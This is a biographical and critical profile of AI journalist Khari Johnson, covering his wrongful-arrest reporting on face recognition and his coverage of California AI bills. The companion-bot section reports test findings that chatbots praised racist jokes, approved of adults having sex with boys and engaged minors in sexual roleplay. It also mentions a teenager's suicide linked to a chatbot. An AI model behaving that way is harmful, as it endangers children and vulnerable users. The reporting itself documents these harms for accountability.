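# Khari Johnson, technology journalist at VentureBeat, WIRED and CalMatters

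## Career from local news to CalMatters

Khari Johnson is an American journalist who has covered artificial intelligence since 2016. He did so first for the technology news site VentureBeat, then for the magazine WIRED, and since the start of 2024 for CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers California policy and politics. Much of his work now is accountability reporting, which checks whether powerful institutions meet their duties, follow the law or do what they say.

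Johnson's work matters to people following AI policy largely because he does it in California, which is home to many of the biggest AI companies and often passes technology laws before other states do. The state government also uses AI and does not always keep track of it. In June 2026, Johnson (2026) reported in *California admits using high-risk AI* that state officials had found six high-risk automated decision systems in use, a year after reporting none. State law defines these as software that helps make, or replaces, human decisions with serious effects on people. The disclosure came in an annual government filing, and Johnson spent most of his early career on similarly dry documents.

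### Local news and crowdfunding

Johnson has a journalism degree from San Francisco State University, with a minor in political science, according to his CalMatters staff profile. Early in his career, he worked for Business 2.0, a magazine about business in the internet era, and San Diego News Network, a local news website. He also contributed to the San Francisco Chronicle, the nonprofit newsroom Voice of San Diego and Real Future, a publication that later became part of Univision. The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab at the University of Virginia has the fullest list of these jobs but gives no dates, so their exact order is unclear.

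The dates of Johnson's career become firm in 2010, when he took over Imperial Beach Patch. Imperial Beach is a small coastal city at the Mexican border, south of San Diego. Patch, which the internet company AOL had bought in 2009, was a network of more than 900 very local news sites. Johnson assigned and edited stories, and reported his own on crime, politics and breaking news. He also wrote a column, Your Town, that explained the agenda of each coming city council meeting in plain English. Because the column ran before the meeting, residents could read about a vote in time to attend and speak.

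Patch had not made a profit by the time AOL sold a majority stake to the investment firm Hale Global in mid-January 2014. On January 29 the new owner laid off all but one of the network's reporter-editors in San Diego County, including Johnson. The best outside evidence on his work there is the San Diego Reader's report on the layoffs, *Patch news lets go of many reporter-editors*. Patch had honored Johnson the year before as one of its "best of the best" employees. Residents mourned the loss, and one of them, Marcus Boyd, predicted that a couple of elected officials would be glad to "stop answering so many questions by a real reporter." This praise is limited evidence, because people who write in about a departing editor mostly liked him. The San Diego Reader also observed that the region's main daily paper, U-T San Diego, appeared to have followed up his stories at least a few times, which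 is stronger evidence.

Later in 2014 Johnson was working on a different project, Through the Cracks, a website about crowdfunded journalism, in which readers pay in advance for a story, a documentary or a whole news outlet through sites such as Kickstarter. About a year in, Johnson wrote in *How crowdfunding is revolutionising journalism* that about a dozen journalists in half a dozen countries were working on the site and had followed thousands of campaigns across dozens of platforms. Trade publications including Nieman Reports and Columbia Journalism Review cited or republished the team's findings.

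He argued for crowdfunding both as a source of money and as a way to give communities a say in what counts as news. A community that thinks the press has dropped a subject can pay someone to keep covering it. One of his examples was Bellingcat, a group of citizen investigators that used a quick fundraising campaign to challenge Russian claims about the downing of flight MH17. He expected crowdfunding to become a normal part of many journalists' jobs, though he acknowledged that it "may not be the silver bullet." He was writing for Positive News, a magazine that was selling shares to its readers at the time, and he expressed support for the sale in the article.

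The platforms ran into trouble soon after the forecast. Nieman Reports' *Crowdfunding the News* reported that Kickstarter had raised a little over $6 million for journalism since 2009, compared with more than $150 billion spent worldwide on digital advertising in a single year. Beacon, a platform built for journalism, raised over $1.5 million in 2015 but then announced that it was closing, as Spot.us and Contributoria had before it. Nieman Reports turned to Johnson to explain the closure, so by then he was an authority on the field's troubles as well as its promise.

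One short piece from this period is a better guide to Johnson's later reporting than the forecasts are. In *Why Kickstarter Is Not The Entire Story of Crowdfunded Journalism*, published in February 2016, Johnson (2016) cautioned that readers might take a new Pew Research Center study for a survey of all crowdfunded journalism, when it covered only one category on one platform. The same gap between what was counted and what readers assume was counted matters a good deal when a state government reports that it has zero high-risk systems.

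Johnson kept Through the Cracks going while he worked as a reporter at NewCo, which the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Khari Johnson* describes as a news startup and event company. He helped create the first editorial products of its publication, NewCo Shift, including a daily newsletter for startups interested in "purpose and profit." He wrote there about smart cities, local economies and how younger workers were changing the office.

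### VentureBeat and WIRED

In June 2016 he moved to VentureBeat, a San Francisco news site that covers technology companies for business readers. He was the first hire for its AI Channel, a small team that reported on how AI was entering business and everyday life. This was more than six years before the release of ChatGPT, when few newsrooms had anyone covering AI full time. Johnson also wrote AI Weekly, which regularly covered current topics in the field. TWIML's *Khari Johnson*, a guest page for an AI podcast, gives his title in those years as senior AI staff writer.

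The usual biographies omit when Johnson joined WIRED, but *Wired hires Johnson to cover artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2021), a trade notice, reported on March 30, 2021, that he had been hired and was expected to start the following month. WIRED is a technology magazine and website for a general audience. Its stories serve a different purpose from VentureBeat's because its readers were more likely to be affected by an AI system than to be deciding whether to buy one, as VentureBeat's readers might be.

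Later employers and hosts have called him a senior writer, a senior staff writer and a senior reporter at WIRED, so his exact title there is unclear. They agree on his subject, which the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab describes as technology, policy and power, often with a focus on how AI can harm people, deepen inequality or violate human rights. The Lab also mentions pieces on space law and on a plan to melt the moon to get to Mars.

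### CalMatters, The Markup and republication

Johnson was one of four reporters who joined CalMatters at the start of 2024, and the newsroom called him its first tech reporter (CalMatters, 2024). CalMatters launched in 2015 to explain state government to Californians. It is nonpartisan and relies on donations, which a dedicated fundraising staff raises.

A few months later, CalMatters greatly expanded its technology coverage. On April 18, 2024, it announced that it was acquiring The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that had been publishing since 2020 and was known for using data analysis to investigate technology. The Markup also builds tools, including Blacklight, which checks websites for threats to visitors' privacy and had by then run more than 13 million scans. In another project, over 5,000 readers helped check whether internet providers were telling the government the truth about the service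 they offered.

When The Markup (2024) explained its merger with CalMatters to readers, it cited Johnson's hiring as one sign that CalMatters was getting serious about technology. Its main argument was that California is a good place to test ideas for the country, because one in eight Americans lives there and its legislature has led on privacy law. The formal announcement from The Markup (2024) also presented Johnson's arrival as a step in adapting CalMatters to a period shaped by technology. Merging organizations tend to speak warmly of each other's staff, so neither text is an independent judgment of his work, but both show that CalMatters had hired him as part of a plan.

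The Markup kept its name and website, but it and CalMatters have since operated as one newsroom, according to the CalMatters job advertisement *Tech Reporter*. This is why some biographies place Johnson at The Markup and others at CalMatters, though they refer to the same job. He has an author page on both sites.

CalMatters lets other outlets republish its work, so Johnson's stories also appear elsewhere. KPBS, the public broadcaster in San Diego, ran the June 2026 story on high-risk systems the same day, with his byline. LAist's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) is the same article, republished by a Los Angeles public radio newsroom with a byline that credits CalMatters but names no reporter. Smaller outlets such as Shasta Scout, in the far north of the state, also carry his work. A policy reader who finds the same story at several outlets could mistake the copies for independent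 confirmation of Johnson's reporting.

His republished stories also give a fair idea of how wide his beat is. Those in Times of San Diego in 2024 included stories on AI projects that went wrong in the state's two largest school districts, broadband money that might bypass poorer areas, and AT&T's attempt to drop landline service. He is no longer the only new hire covering technology. In August 2026, Roush (2026) reported in *CalMatters hires Ortiz as tech reporter* that Katherine Ortiz was joining from Business Insider.

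### What Johnson says he is trying to do

According to his CalMatters profile, Johnson began covering AI with "a consumer technology approach driven by products and profit," until "human rights abuses and extreme power imbalances" gradually moved him toward the effects of technology on society and the public interest. The Karsh Institute's *Khari Johnson*, a University of Virginia page, is slightly more concrete. It describes him as starting with consumer technology and startup funding rounds, and now writing about policies that could protect human rights and about AI in policing, schools and health care. The Pulitzer Center's *Khari Johnson* repeats the CalMatters version almost word for word. These pages are in the third person, but the motives in them can only have come from Johnson, so they amount to a single statement by him.

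That account fits the record fairly well, with two adjustments. Johnson's turn toward ethics and policy began before WIRED, since Roush described him in 2021 as already covering both at VentureBeat, alongside advances in the technology itself. His interest in holding officials to account also predates his interest in AI, going back to when he explained council agendas to readers in Imperial Beach. The commercial phase looks more like a few years, at NewCo and early on at VentureBeat, between two periods of public-interest work.

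According to the profile, Johnson also aims to tell stories about people harmed by AI and to "demand accountability." It includes a request for readers to get in touch if they know someone who has been harmed. This approach is frank, but it limits what the stories can prove. A reporter who looks for people harmed by AI will find some, and a well-documented case can establish that a harm happened, how, and who was responsible. It can't show how common the harm is or how the same system performs for everyone else. Readers need other evidence for that, such as an audit or a full set of records, and it is worth checking whether he has it in each story.

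### Fellowships, talks and prizes

During the 2024–25 academic year, Johnson was a practitioner fellow at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab while reporting for CalMatters. He has a longer connection with the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism and is separate from the Pulitzer Prizes. The center lists him as a grantee, and he has been a guest speaker for its AI Accountability Network, which supports reporting on AI. The program for the center's August 2026 *AI, Journalism and Public Trust Symposium* at the University of California, Berkeley, listed him on a panel about the ethics and human impact of AI reporting, with Garance Burke of the Associated Press among the other speakers.

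Johnson has been both a member and a board member of the Society of Professional Journalists, a national association that promotes ethical standards and defends press freedom, and biographies differ on which role they list. The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Board of Directors appoints Beatrice Forman, Joseph Hernandez and Khari Johnson* (2024) records his appointment on October 16, 2024, as one of nine directors. The appointment was for the rest of a two-year term that Chris Vaccaro had given up to become vice president. Vaccaro had won the seat in 2023, so the term would have ended in the fall of 2025.

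On February 27, 2026, Johnson spoke on the Knight Science Journalism Program's panel about AI, journalism and democracy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He and the other speakers, investigative reporter Lam Thuy Vo, brain-computer interface researcher Nataliya Kos'myna and media scholar John Wihbey, discussed free speech and how AI might affect an informed public. He has also talked about AI's harms on NPR and MSNBC, at WIRED's 30th anniversary event and at the Democracy Summit at Howard University, and he moderated a session on technology reporting at the 2025 Bay Area Book Festival. He has spoken to students at universities including Northwestern and McGill.

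Johnson does not appear to have won a major journalism prize. CalMatters' awards list names dozens of its reporters but includes no award in his name. That list would not cover his years at VentureBeat and WIRED, but his biographies mention no prize from those years either. The only staff honor on record is Patch's "best of the best" in 2013.

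## Reporting for VentureBeat and WIRED on AI products, ethics and wrongful arrests

### From product news to an essay on power

In his first year at VentureBeat, Johnson wrote many stories about things readers could buy or download. Fortune republished ten of his stories between December 12, 2016, and February 10, 2017. They covered topics such as Amazon's efforts to make Alexa sound less robotic, planning a night out entirely through iMessage, and a Facebook Messenger chatbot of Pope Francis. The only one about ethics, from January 10, 2017, covered the launch of a $27 million fund by the founders of LinkedIn and eBay to tackle the ethics of AI. Fortune probably picked stories for a general business audience, so these ten may make his work look lighter than it was. Still, they fit the consumer approach that Johnson describes on his CalMatters profile.

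*AI Ethics is All About Power* (Johnson, November 2019) opens with Pope Francis warning Facebook executives, investors and regulators that technology could lead to a barbarism in which the strongest make the law. Johnson argued that debates about AI ethics are mostly about power, even when nobody uses the word. He wrote that people with power decide which problems matter, whom the products serve and what rules governments write. He compared power to gravity, an invisible force that acts on every ethical question in AI.

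Much of his evidence was about who was missing from the industry. Women did only 18% of the research published at major AI conferences and made up 15% of research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Immigration officials had rejected visa applications from about half the people due to attend a Black in AI workshop in Montreal. Nonprofits that were supposed to help big companies write ethical standards often couldn't afford the flights to meetings.

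These specific examples are the best part of the VentureBeat essay, and some of its other evidence is weaker. To show that a few companies dominate AI, Johnson wrote that businesses with at least 250 employees account for 88.5% of research and development spending, but that figure is for research in general. He also found power at work almost everywhere, from bail algorithms to a volunteer project translating African languages, so the idea doesn't help much in telling harmful systems from useful ones. VentureBeat published a special issue on the theme, *Power in AI*, which included a sponsored article on "reclaiming human power" from the head of Dataiku, an AI software company.

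One comparison in the essay anticipates his work at WIRED. Johnson wrote that while Elon Musk and others dwelt on hypothetical dangers, the Detroit police were already testing real-time face recognition. The software compares a face in an image with a database and returns possible matches. Detroit police had already arrested one innocent man after such a match, and they arrested another two months after the essay.

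### How a face match became an arrest

In WIRED's *How Wrongful Arrests Based on AI Derailed 3 Men's Lives* (2022), Johnson told the stories of three Black fathers: Michael Oliver and Robert Williams of Detroit, and Nijeer Parks of New Jersey. He interviewed each of them and read the court filings, because several of the key facts come from lawsuits that were still undecided.

The Williams case began in 2018, when someone stole five watches worth $3,600 from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the surveillance video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams. The search returned his expired driver's license photo as a possible match. Detroit police put that photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had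 not been in the store that day and had only watched the same footage. The contractor chose Williams. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant and, the ACLU alleges, left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the lineup were.

The lineup added almost no new evidence, because the contractor was comparing photos with the same poor footage that the software had used to find Williams.

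In January 2020 police arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours in a cell with about a dozen other people. A live Instagram video showed him singing 50 miles away around the time of the theft, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months after the arrest. By then his daughters were playing cops and robbers with their father as the robber. More than a year later the older girl, Julia, closed all the blinds, called a family meeting and announced that a character from one of her toys had stolen the watches. Williams has had several strokes since the arrest. He wonders whether stress from the case or the deaths of two siblings contributed, and Johnson rightly draws no conclusion.

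Parks spent longer in jail. In January 2019, a man accused of shoplifting snacks from a hotel gift shop in Woodbridge, New Jersey, left a fake Tennessee driver's license behind and nearly hit an officer with a car as he fled. Police sent the license photo to a crime center, where a face recognition system matched it to Parks. When Parks heard that officers had looked for him at his grandmother's home, he went to a police station to clear his name, where officers arrested him.

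Parks spent 10 days in jail. He had earlier drug convictions and faced a possible 25 years, so he considered pleading guilty to something he hadn't done. About six months later, he got a new phone and was looking through old photos when he found a screenshot of a receipt for money he had sent his fiancée from Paterson, 30 miles from the hotel, at about the time of the theft. Prosecutors took several more months to drop the case. Parks says the arrest is part of the reason he and his fiancée are no longer together, and it led to his first conversation with his 10-year-old son about how Black men have to behave around police. Woodbridge officials denied the allegations in his lawsuit. Idemia, which made the software, did not respond to Johnson's request for comment.

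Oliver's case had an eyewitness, a teacher who was filming a fight outside a Detroit school when a man grabbed the phone and threw it to the ground. The teacher first named a former student, but picked Oliver from a photo lineup after police ran a screenshot from the video through face recognition. Officers arrested Oliver during a traffic stop in July 2019, although he had been at work at the time of the incident. He has several tattoos, but none were visible on the man in the video. His public defender noticed almost immediately that the two men looked different, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Oliver lost his job painting car parts and said it took about a year for life to return to normal. Johnson does not say how long he was in custody.

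All three men told Johnson they wanted police to stop using face recognition in criminal investigations, at least temporarily. They later opposed a California bill on the subject, according to Local News Matters' *These wrongly arrested Black men say a new bill would let police*.

### Whether the software or the police caused the harm

James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, apologized for the Williams arrest but told the city's police commissioners that the cause was "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and a supervisor's poor management, not a flaw in face recognition or department policy.

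A lot of the evidence supports Craig on the first point. Nobody asked Williams where he had been on the day of the theft. Oliver's lawyer said the detective, who also handled the Williams case, had not questioned Oliver or watched the full video before the arrest. Craig himself said police realized their mistake four days after arresting Williams, when the detective reviewed security footage and saw a different man. The detective could have reviewed it before applying for a warrant. Lawyers for both Detroit men agree that the investigations were poor, but they also blame overreliance on the software.

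Craig's reply wrongly treats the software and the police work as separate causes. A search is designed to find people who look like the suspect. If police put one of them in a lineup with five others chosen less carefully, a witness will tend to pick the lookalike. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer for Williams, called this using a computer to create "a rigged lineup". The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to such lineups. The software's mistake therefore weakens the check that police would normally use to catch it, and an officer who follows a seemingly sensible procedure can still get a confident identification of the wrong man.

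Craig's own estimate weakens his defense. He acknowledged that if Detroit officers used face recognition alone, it would misidentify people "96% of the time," according to the Innocence Project's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong*. At that error rate, detectives should assume that any match is wrong until they find other evidence. This is a good argument for better police work, but it also means the tool will regularly give detectives innocent suspects.

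Craig's defense is weaker on policy. In July 2019 he promised that police would never arrest anyone on a face match alone, and less than a week later they arrested Oliver. In September the commissioners limited the technology to violent crimes and home invasions, but police arrested Williams for shoplifting four months later. Craig explained that both searches came before the new policy. That is a fair point, but it means that officers had no specific rules when they ran the searches, and that nobody went back to check the resulting warrants. In 2024 the department told Michigan Public that it had created its face recognition policy after the Williams arrest, which does not fit the dates in Johnson's story.

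The phrase "arrests based on AI" in WIRED's headline is therefore a little too simple, especially for Oliver, whom a real witness identified. These men went to jail because the software matched the wrong man and the police failed to test the match, and neither error would have been enough alone.

The role of race is harder to judge from three cases. Johnson cites tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, and by the researcher Joy Buolamwini that found higher error rates for people with darker skin. Those tests are much better evidence of bias than the fact that all three men are Black. The Marshall Project (2023), a nonprofit newsroom that covers criminal justice, noted that others think the technology is improving fast and that concerns about bias may be overblown. Even an unbiased system would return lookalikes, so better accuracy across races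 would not solve the lineup problem.

### Hidden searches and Alonzo Sawyer

In a companion article, *The Hidden Role of Facial Recognition Tech in Many Arrests*, Johnson (2022) explained that nobody knows how often this happens because, in most of the US, neither police nor prosecutors have to tell defendants that they used face recognition. His opening example was a man accused of stealing socks from a store in the Bronx. The man said that during the theft he was at a hospital less than a mile away, waiting for his son, who was born about an hour later. His public defender learned about the face match only because she called the district attorney's office to ask how police had found him.

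A defense lawyer can't challenge a search that nobody has disclosed. Some innocent people may also plead guilty, as Parks considered doing, and their cases then look like successes for the software. Both problems suggest that the known cases are an undercount, though its size is unknown.

In 2023 Johnson reported for WIRED on Alonzo Sawyer, a Maryland man in his mid-fifties whom police jailed in spring 2022 for allegedly assaulting a bus driver near Baltimore and stealing the driver's phone. According to *Does AI Lead Police to Ignore Contradictory Evidence?*, a New Yorker article republished by Reader Supported News, an analyst in a neighboring county's prosecutor's office ran a picture of the attacker, whose cap and hoodie partly hid his face, through facial recognition software. The software returned a list of possible matches, and it was the analyst who thought Sawyer stood out.

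Sawyer's wife told the authorities that the man in the footage was much younger and shorter than her husband. According to LEVEL's *Another Black Man Falsely Accused Thanks to Facial-Recognition Technology*, she also pointed out that the man had no facial hair or gaps between his teeth, and didn't walk like Sawyer, whose right foot turns out. Anyone could have checked these differences by looking at the two men. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, argues that an AI match can cause tunnel vision, in which investigators become attached to one suspect and discount evidence against their theory. Sawyer's case fits that explanation, though a single case isn't enough to distinguish the influence of a computer from ordinary police stubbornness.

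### The Detroit settlement and later arrests

Detroit settled with Williams on June 28, 2024. The city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, the settlement also bars Detroit police from arresting someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. Before holding a lineup after a match, police must have independent evidence linking the person to the crime. The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

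Williams had wanted Detroit to stop using face recognition altogether. The settlement instead changes how police investigate, which roughly fits Craig's diagnosis. But the ban on immediate lineups also reflects the ACLU's argument, because it makes sense only if the software can mislead witnesses.

Police elsewhere have made similar mistakes. In April 2025, New York police wrongly arrested Trevis Williams, who is unconnected to the Detroit case, for flashing. He weighed 230 pounds, while the victim had described a man of about 160, according to a New York Times report quoted in FlowingData's *Facial recognition software leads to wrong man arrested for flashing* (2025). He spent more than two days in jail. That July, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. Lipps was in jail for about six months and sued for $10 million, TechSpot reported in *Grandmother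 jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

The case of Jalil Richardson, a father of 10 from Charlotte, North Carolina, is the most useful test of Craig's argument. Jacksonville police suspected him of selling a stolen car in Florida in 2025, and he spent 83 days in custody in the two states before prosecutors dropped the charges. His timecards showed that he had been at work about 400 miles away. According to Gizmodo's *AI Facial Recognition Software Leads to False Arrests, Ruined Lives in Florida*, the sheriff's office defended its investigation, saying that face recognition was only one tool, that the victim and the victim's brother had both picked Richardson from photo lineups, and that two judges had found probable cause. So this time several checks all failed. Under Detroit's rules, officers would have needed independent evidence before showing anyone those lineups.

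Officers may also misunderstand match scores. Richardson's wife said police had told the family about an "85% match." In another Jacksonville-area case, the software gave a 93% match to Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. These scores measure how similar two faces look to the software, not the probability that they belong to the same person, and in a large database many strangers can look alike. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers allege that an officer treated the match as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favor out of the warrant application. That evidence included a restaurant employee's statement that the suspect was a regular, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

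By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 such arrests in the US, up from 14 that April. The count has grown considerably since Johnson profiled three men, but it is a poor measure of whether the problem is getting worse. The fourteenth case, which Yu and Wessler describe in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, was that of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom police had arrested in 2021. She is white, which is one reason the ACLU now presents the problem as a danger to everyone, while still noting that most known victims are Black. No one has a reliable count of the searches police run, so no one knows how often they lead to a wrongful arrest.

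The law may be moving toward Detroit's position. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a face match. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing and the case continues. The ruling might not help someone like Richardson, because police can present a tainted lineup as corroboration.

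### Iran's hijab law

In January 2023, Johnson reported in WIRED's *Iran Says Face Recognition Will ID Women Breaking Hijab Laws* that the head of an Iranian agency that enforces morality law had announced plans to identify women without hijabs by checking their faces against a national identity database. The official made the statement in September 2022, two weeks before Jina Mahsa Amini died after morality police took her into custody. Her death set off huge protests.

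It was much less clear whether Iran was already doing this. Shaparak Shajarizadeh, an activist who had fled to Canada after three arrests over the hijab law, said police were arresting people at home a day or two after an alleged offense. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at the University of Oxford, had heard of women receiving citations in the mail without having met an officer. Johnson wrote that police could have identified the women in other ways, but that activists feared the pattern meant police were using face recognition. If so, he wrote, this was "perhaps" the first known case of a government using the technology to impose a religious dress law on women.

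That caution was right, because Iran also has informants and monitors social media. But elsewhere in the article, Johnson states as fact that Iranian traffic officials began using face recognition in 2020 to issue fines and to text women warnings about wearing a hijab in their cars. If that is correct, a form of the practice was already more than two years old. Johnson doesn't give a source for this or explain how it fits with the article's doubts.

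He had firmer evidence that Iran had the equipment. IPVM, which covers the surveillance industry, had found that the Iranian website of Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker, once listed the Revolutionary Guard and the police as customers. The US put sanctions on Tiandy in December 2022. This evidence shows that Iranian security agencies could get the technology, but not that they used it to find particular women.

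Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, dropped some of the caution when it picked up Johnson's story. Its report ran in Kenya as Citizen Digital's *Iran may be using facial recognition technology to police hijab law* (2023). The headline kept the more careful "may," but the text said WIRED had reported that Iran was "likely" using the technology on women, a stronger claim than Johnson had made. Voice of America also combined the arrests after protests with the separate accounts of women who had never met an officer, which made the pattern seem stronger than it was.

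### LaMDA and present harms

In June 2022 Google placed an engineer, Blake Lemoine, on leave after he publicly claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient. Johnson (2022) covered the episode in *LaMDA and the Sentient AI Trap*, quoting Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at the AI company Hugging Face. She thought there was a large gap between what people said about AI and what it could do, and blamed much of it on companies trying to sell products. She argued that speculation about sentience encourages people to rely on impressions instead of scientific proof, and distracts them from "countless ethical and social justice questions" that AI already raises.

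This is Pistilli's view, but Johnson expressed a similar one in 2019, when he contrasted Musk's hypotheticals with face recognition in Detroit. He was right that the arrests deserved more attention, but it is less clear that speculation was the reason they didn't get it. Police secrecy and weak disclosure rules, which Johnson documented, seem like more direct explanations. His 2019 essay also took forecasts of mass job losses seriously, so he was not against thinking about the future.

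Pistilli's comments come from an earlier stage of the debate about sentience. AI developers disagree about it. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, was banning extreme cruelty toward them. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

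## Reporting on California's AI bills

A bill becomes law in California when the Senate and the Assembly pass the same text and the governor signs it or, rarely, lets it take effect unsigned. The state's AI rules also affect people outside the state because so many AI companies are based there, including 35 of the top 50 in 2024, according to a Forbes list that CALÓ News cited.

### Face recognition as the sole reason for an arrest

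At CalMatters, Johnson wrote again about the three men he had profiled for WIRED, who now opposed a bill meant to protect people like them. Assembly Bill 1814, by Phil Ting, a San Francisco Democrat, would have barred police from using a face recognition match as the sole reason for a search, an arrest or a warrant. The Assembly had passed it without opposition, and on June 12, 2024, the Senate Public Safety Committee voted unanimously to advance it after a contentious hearing. Johnson covered the vote in The Markup's *These Wrongly Arrested Black Men Say a California Bill Would Let Police* (2024).

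Ting's starting point was that California had no rule on police use of face recognition. A temporary ban on using it with police body cameras, which Ting had also written, ended in January 2023, and since then police could run a search without anyone's permission. The new bill would have required officers to find additional evidence before acting on a match, while letting cities pass their own bans. The Security Industry Association, a trade group, supported it as a way to build public trust in the technology. The California Police Chiefs Association stressed the technology's value for solving serious crimes, citing a shooting at a newspaper's offices in Maryland and a rape in New York.

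The men objected that police in their cases had already used evidence beyond the match. In Robert Williams's case, the security contractor had also picked him from a lineup. Williams told Johnson that police "did exactly what AB 1814 would require them to do." David Robinson, Michael Oliver's lawyer, testified that the warrant request in that case relied only on a match and a photo lineup. The detective had been warned that the match was an "investigative lead only" but trusted it anyway. Robinson blamed this on automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine over one's own judgment. Nijeer Parks also thought police stop investigating once the software gives them a name.

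Ting maintained that the bill would have prevented wrongful arrests like those in Detroit. The men had the better argument on that point, because a lineup choice looks very much like the additional evidence the bill required. Johnson doesn't say outright who was right, but he points out that similar warnings failed to protect Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland. Detroit's settlement with Williams, which came sixteen days after the hearing, requires independent evidence before a lineup. A similar clause in the bill would have answered much of the men's criticism.

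It is harder to say whether a weak law would have been worse than none. Tsukayama (2024) argued that it would have been, in *Weak “Guardrails” on Police Face Recognition Use Make Things Worse*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The ACLU of Northern California argued that face recognition was in a legal gray area and that the bill would have given it the state's approval. The ACLU also objected that police could have built search databases from state photo records, including Department of Motor Vehicles photos.

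This argument assumes that legal uncertainty restrains police, but Johnson's story contains some evidence that it doesn't. San Francisco banned face recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post found that its police got around the restrictions by asking neighboring departments to run searches. If a ban couldn't stop them, legal uncertainty probably wouldn't either. The same evidence suggests that police might also have ignored Ting's bill, AB 1814. Opponents complained in a letter that the bill gave people no way to learn that police had searched for their face or to make sure that police complied.

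Johnson's headline and opening focused on the bill's opponents, but he reported the other side properly. He included both reactions from Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney who first responded badly to the bill and later contacted him again to call it "an important first step." Johnson made one small mistake, dating the accusation against Oliver to 2020 although police had arrested Oliver in July 2019.

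AB 1814 did not become law, so California got neither Ting's minimum safeguard nor the ban that his critics wanted.

### Companion bots for children

Companion bots are chatbots that play a friend, a romantic partner or a dead relative. Johnson's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots* (The Markup, April 2025) reports on a risk assessment of them by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The group evaluated bots from Nomi, Character.ai, Replika and Snapchat with input from a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school. The bots gushed over racist jokes, approved of adults having sex with young boys, and joined in sexual roleplay with users of any age. Darja Djordjevic, a Stanford doctor who worked on the assessment, was surprised by how quickly conversations became sexually explicit. The group concluded that children should not use companion bots.

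Johnson doesn't say in the story how many conversations the testers had or how often the bots gave such replies, so the findings show that the bots could behave this way, but not how likely a child was to encounter it. The medical claims are even less certain. Johnson writes that Djordjevic and her coauthors believe companion bots can worsen depression, anxiety and psychosis. He also mentions a study by other Stanford researchers that supported using bots against loneliness. The assessment called that study limited because its subjects had used Replika for only a month, but it also said that nobody had had time to understand the long-term risks.

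Two bills were already before the legislature when the assessment came out. Common Sense supported both, so it was an interested party as well as a tester. Senate Bill 243 would have required chatbot makers to adopt protocols for conversations about self-harm and to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after forming an intimate relationship with a Character.ai chatbot, spoke in favor of the bill. She claimed in a lawsuit that the company was complicit, which it denied. Assembly Bill 1064 would have required labels based on a system's risk to children and banned emotionally manipulative chatbots.

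TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they shared the goals of SB 243, but they wanted a clearer definition of a companion chatbot and opposed letting individuals sue. EFF said the bill "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny" and warned that age checks would threaten every user's privacy. Nomi's maker said its product was not for minors. Character.ai pointed to a feature that detects talk of self-harm and sometimes refers users to a crisis line. Neither company responded to the test results.

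Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 that fall, Lecher reported in *Regulate AI chatbots*, another CalMatters piece. According to Tech Policy Press, several trade groups that had opposed both bills had by then come to support SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, after winning significant concessions. AB 1064 had become a ban on offering minors any companion bot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other specified dangers. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, Newsom objected to "such broad restrictions."

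SB 243 addresses the assessment's most disturbing finding. It requires companies to prevent their bots from producing sexually explicit material for minors, to remind minors to take breaks and to tell them they are talking to AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). But it lets children use the bots, which Common Sense had advised against. Lawmakers tried again in 2026 with SB 1119, which passed the Senate 39–0, and AB 2023, which the Assembly passed in May. In its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026), Common Sense Media praised both bills for targeting the design of the products.

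### Data centers and the lobbying against new rules

AI companies need huge data centers, which had become unpopular by 2026. In *The Data Center Backlash Is Here*, Ortiz and Johnson (2026) cited a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, had banned them permanently. The story came out on August 28, as seven bills neared final votes. A year earlier, four attempts at regulation had failed or been greatly weakened after industry lobbying. Newsom had vetoed a bill on disclosing water use and signed just one bill, which required only a study.

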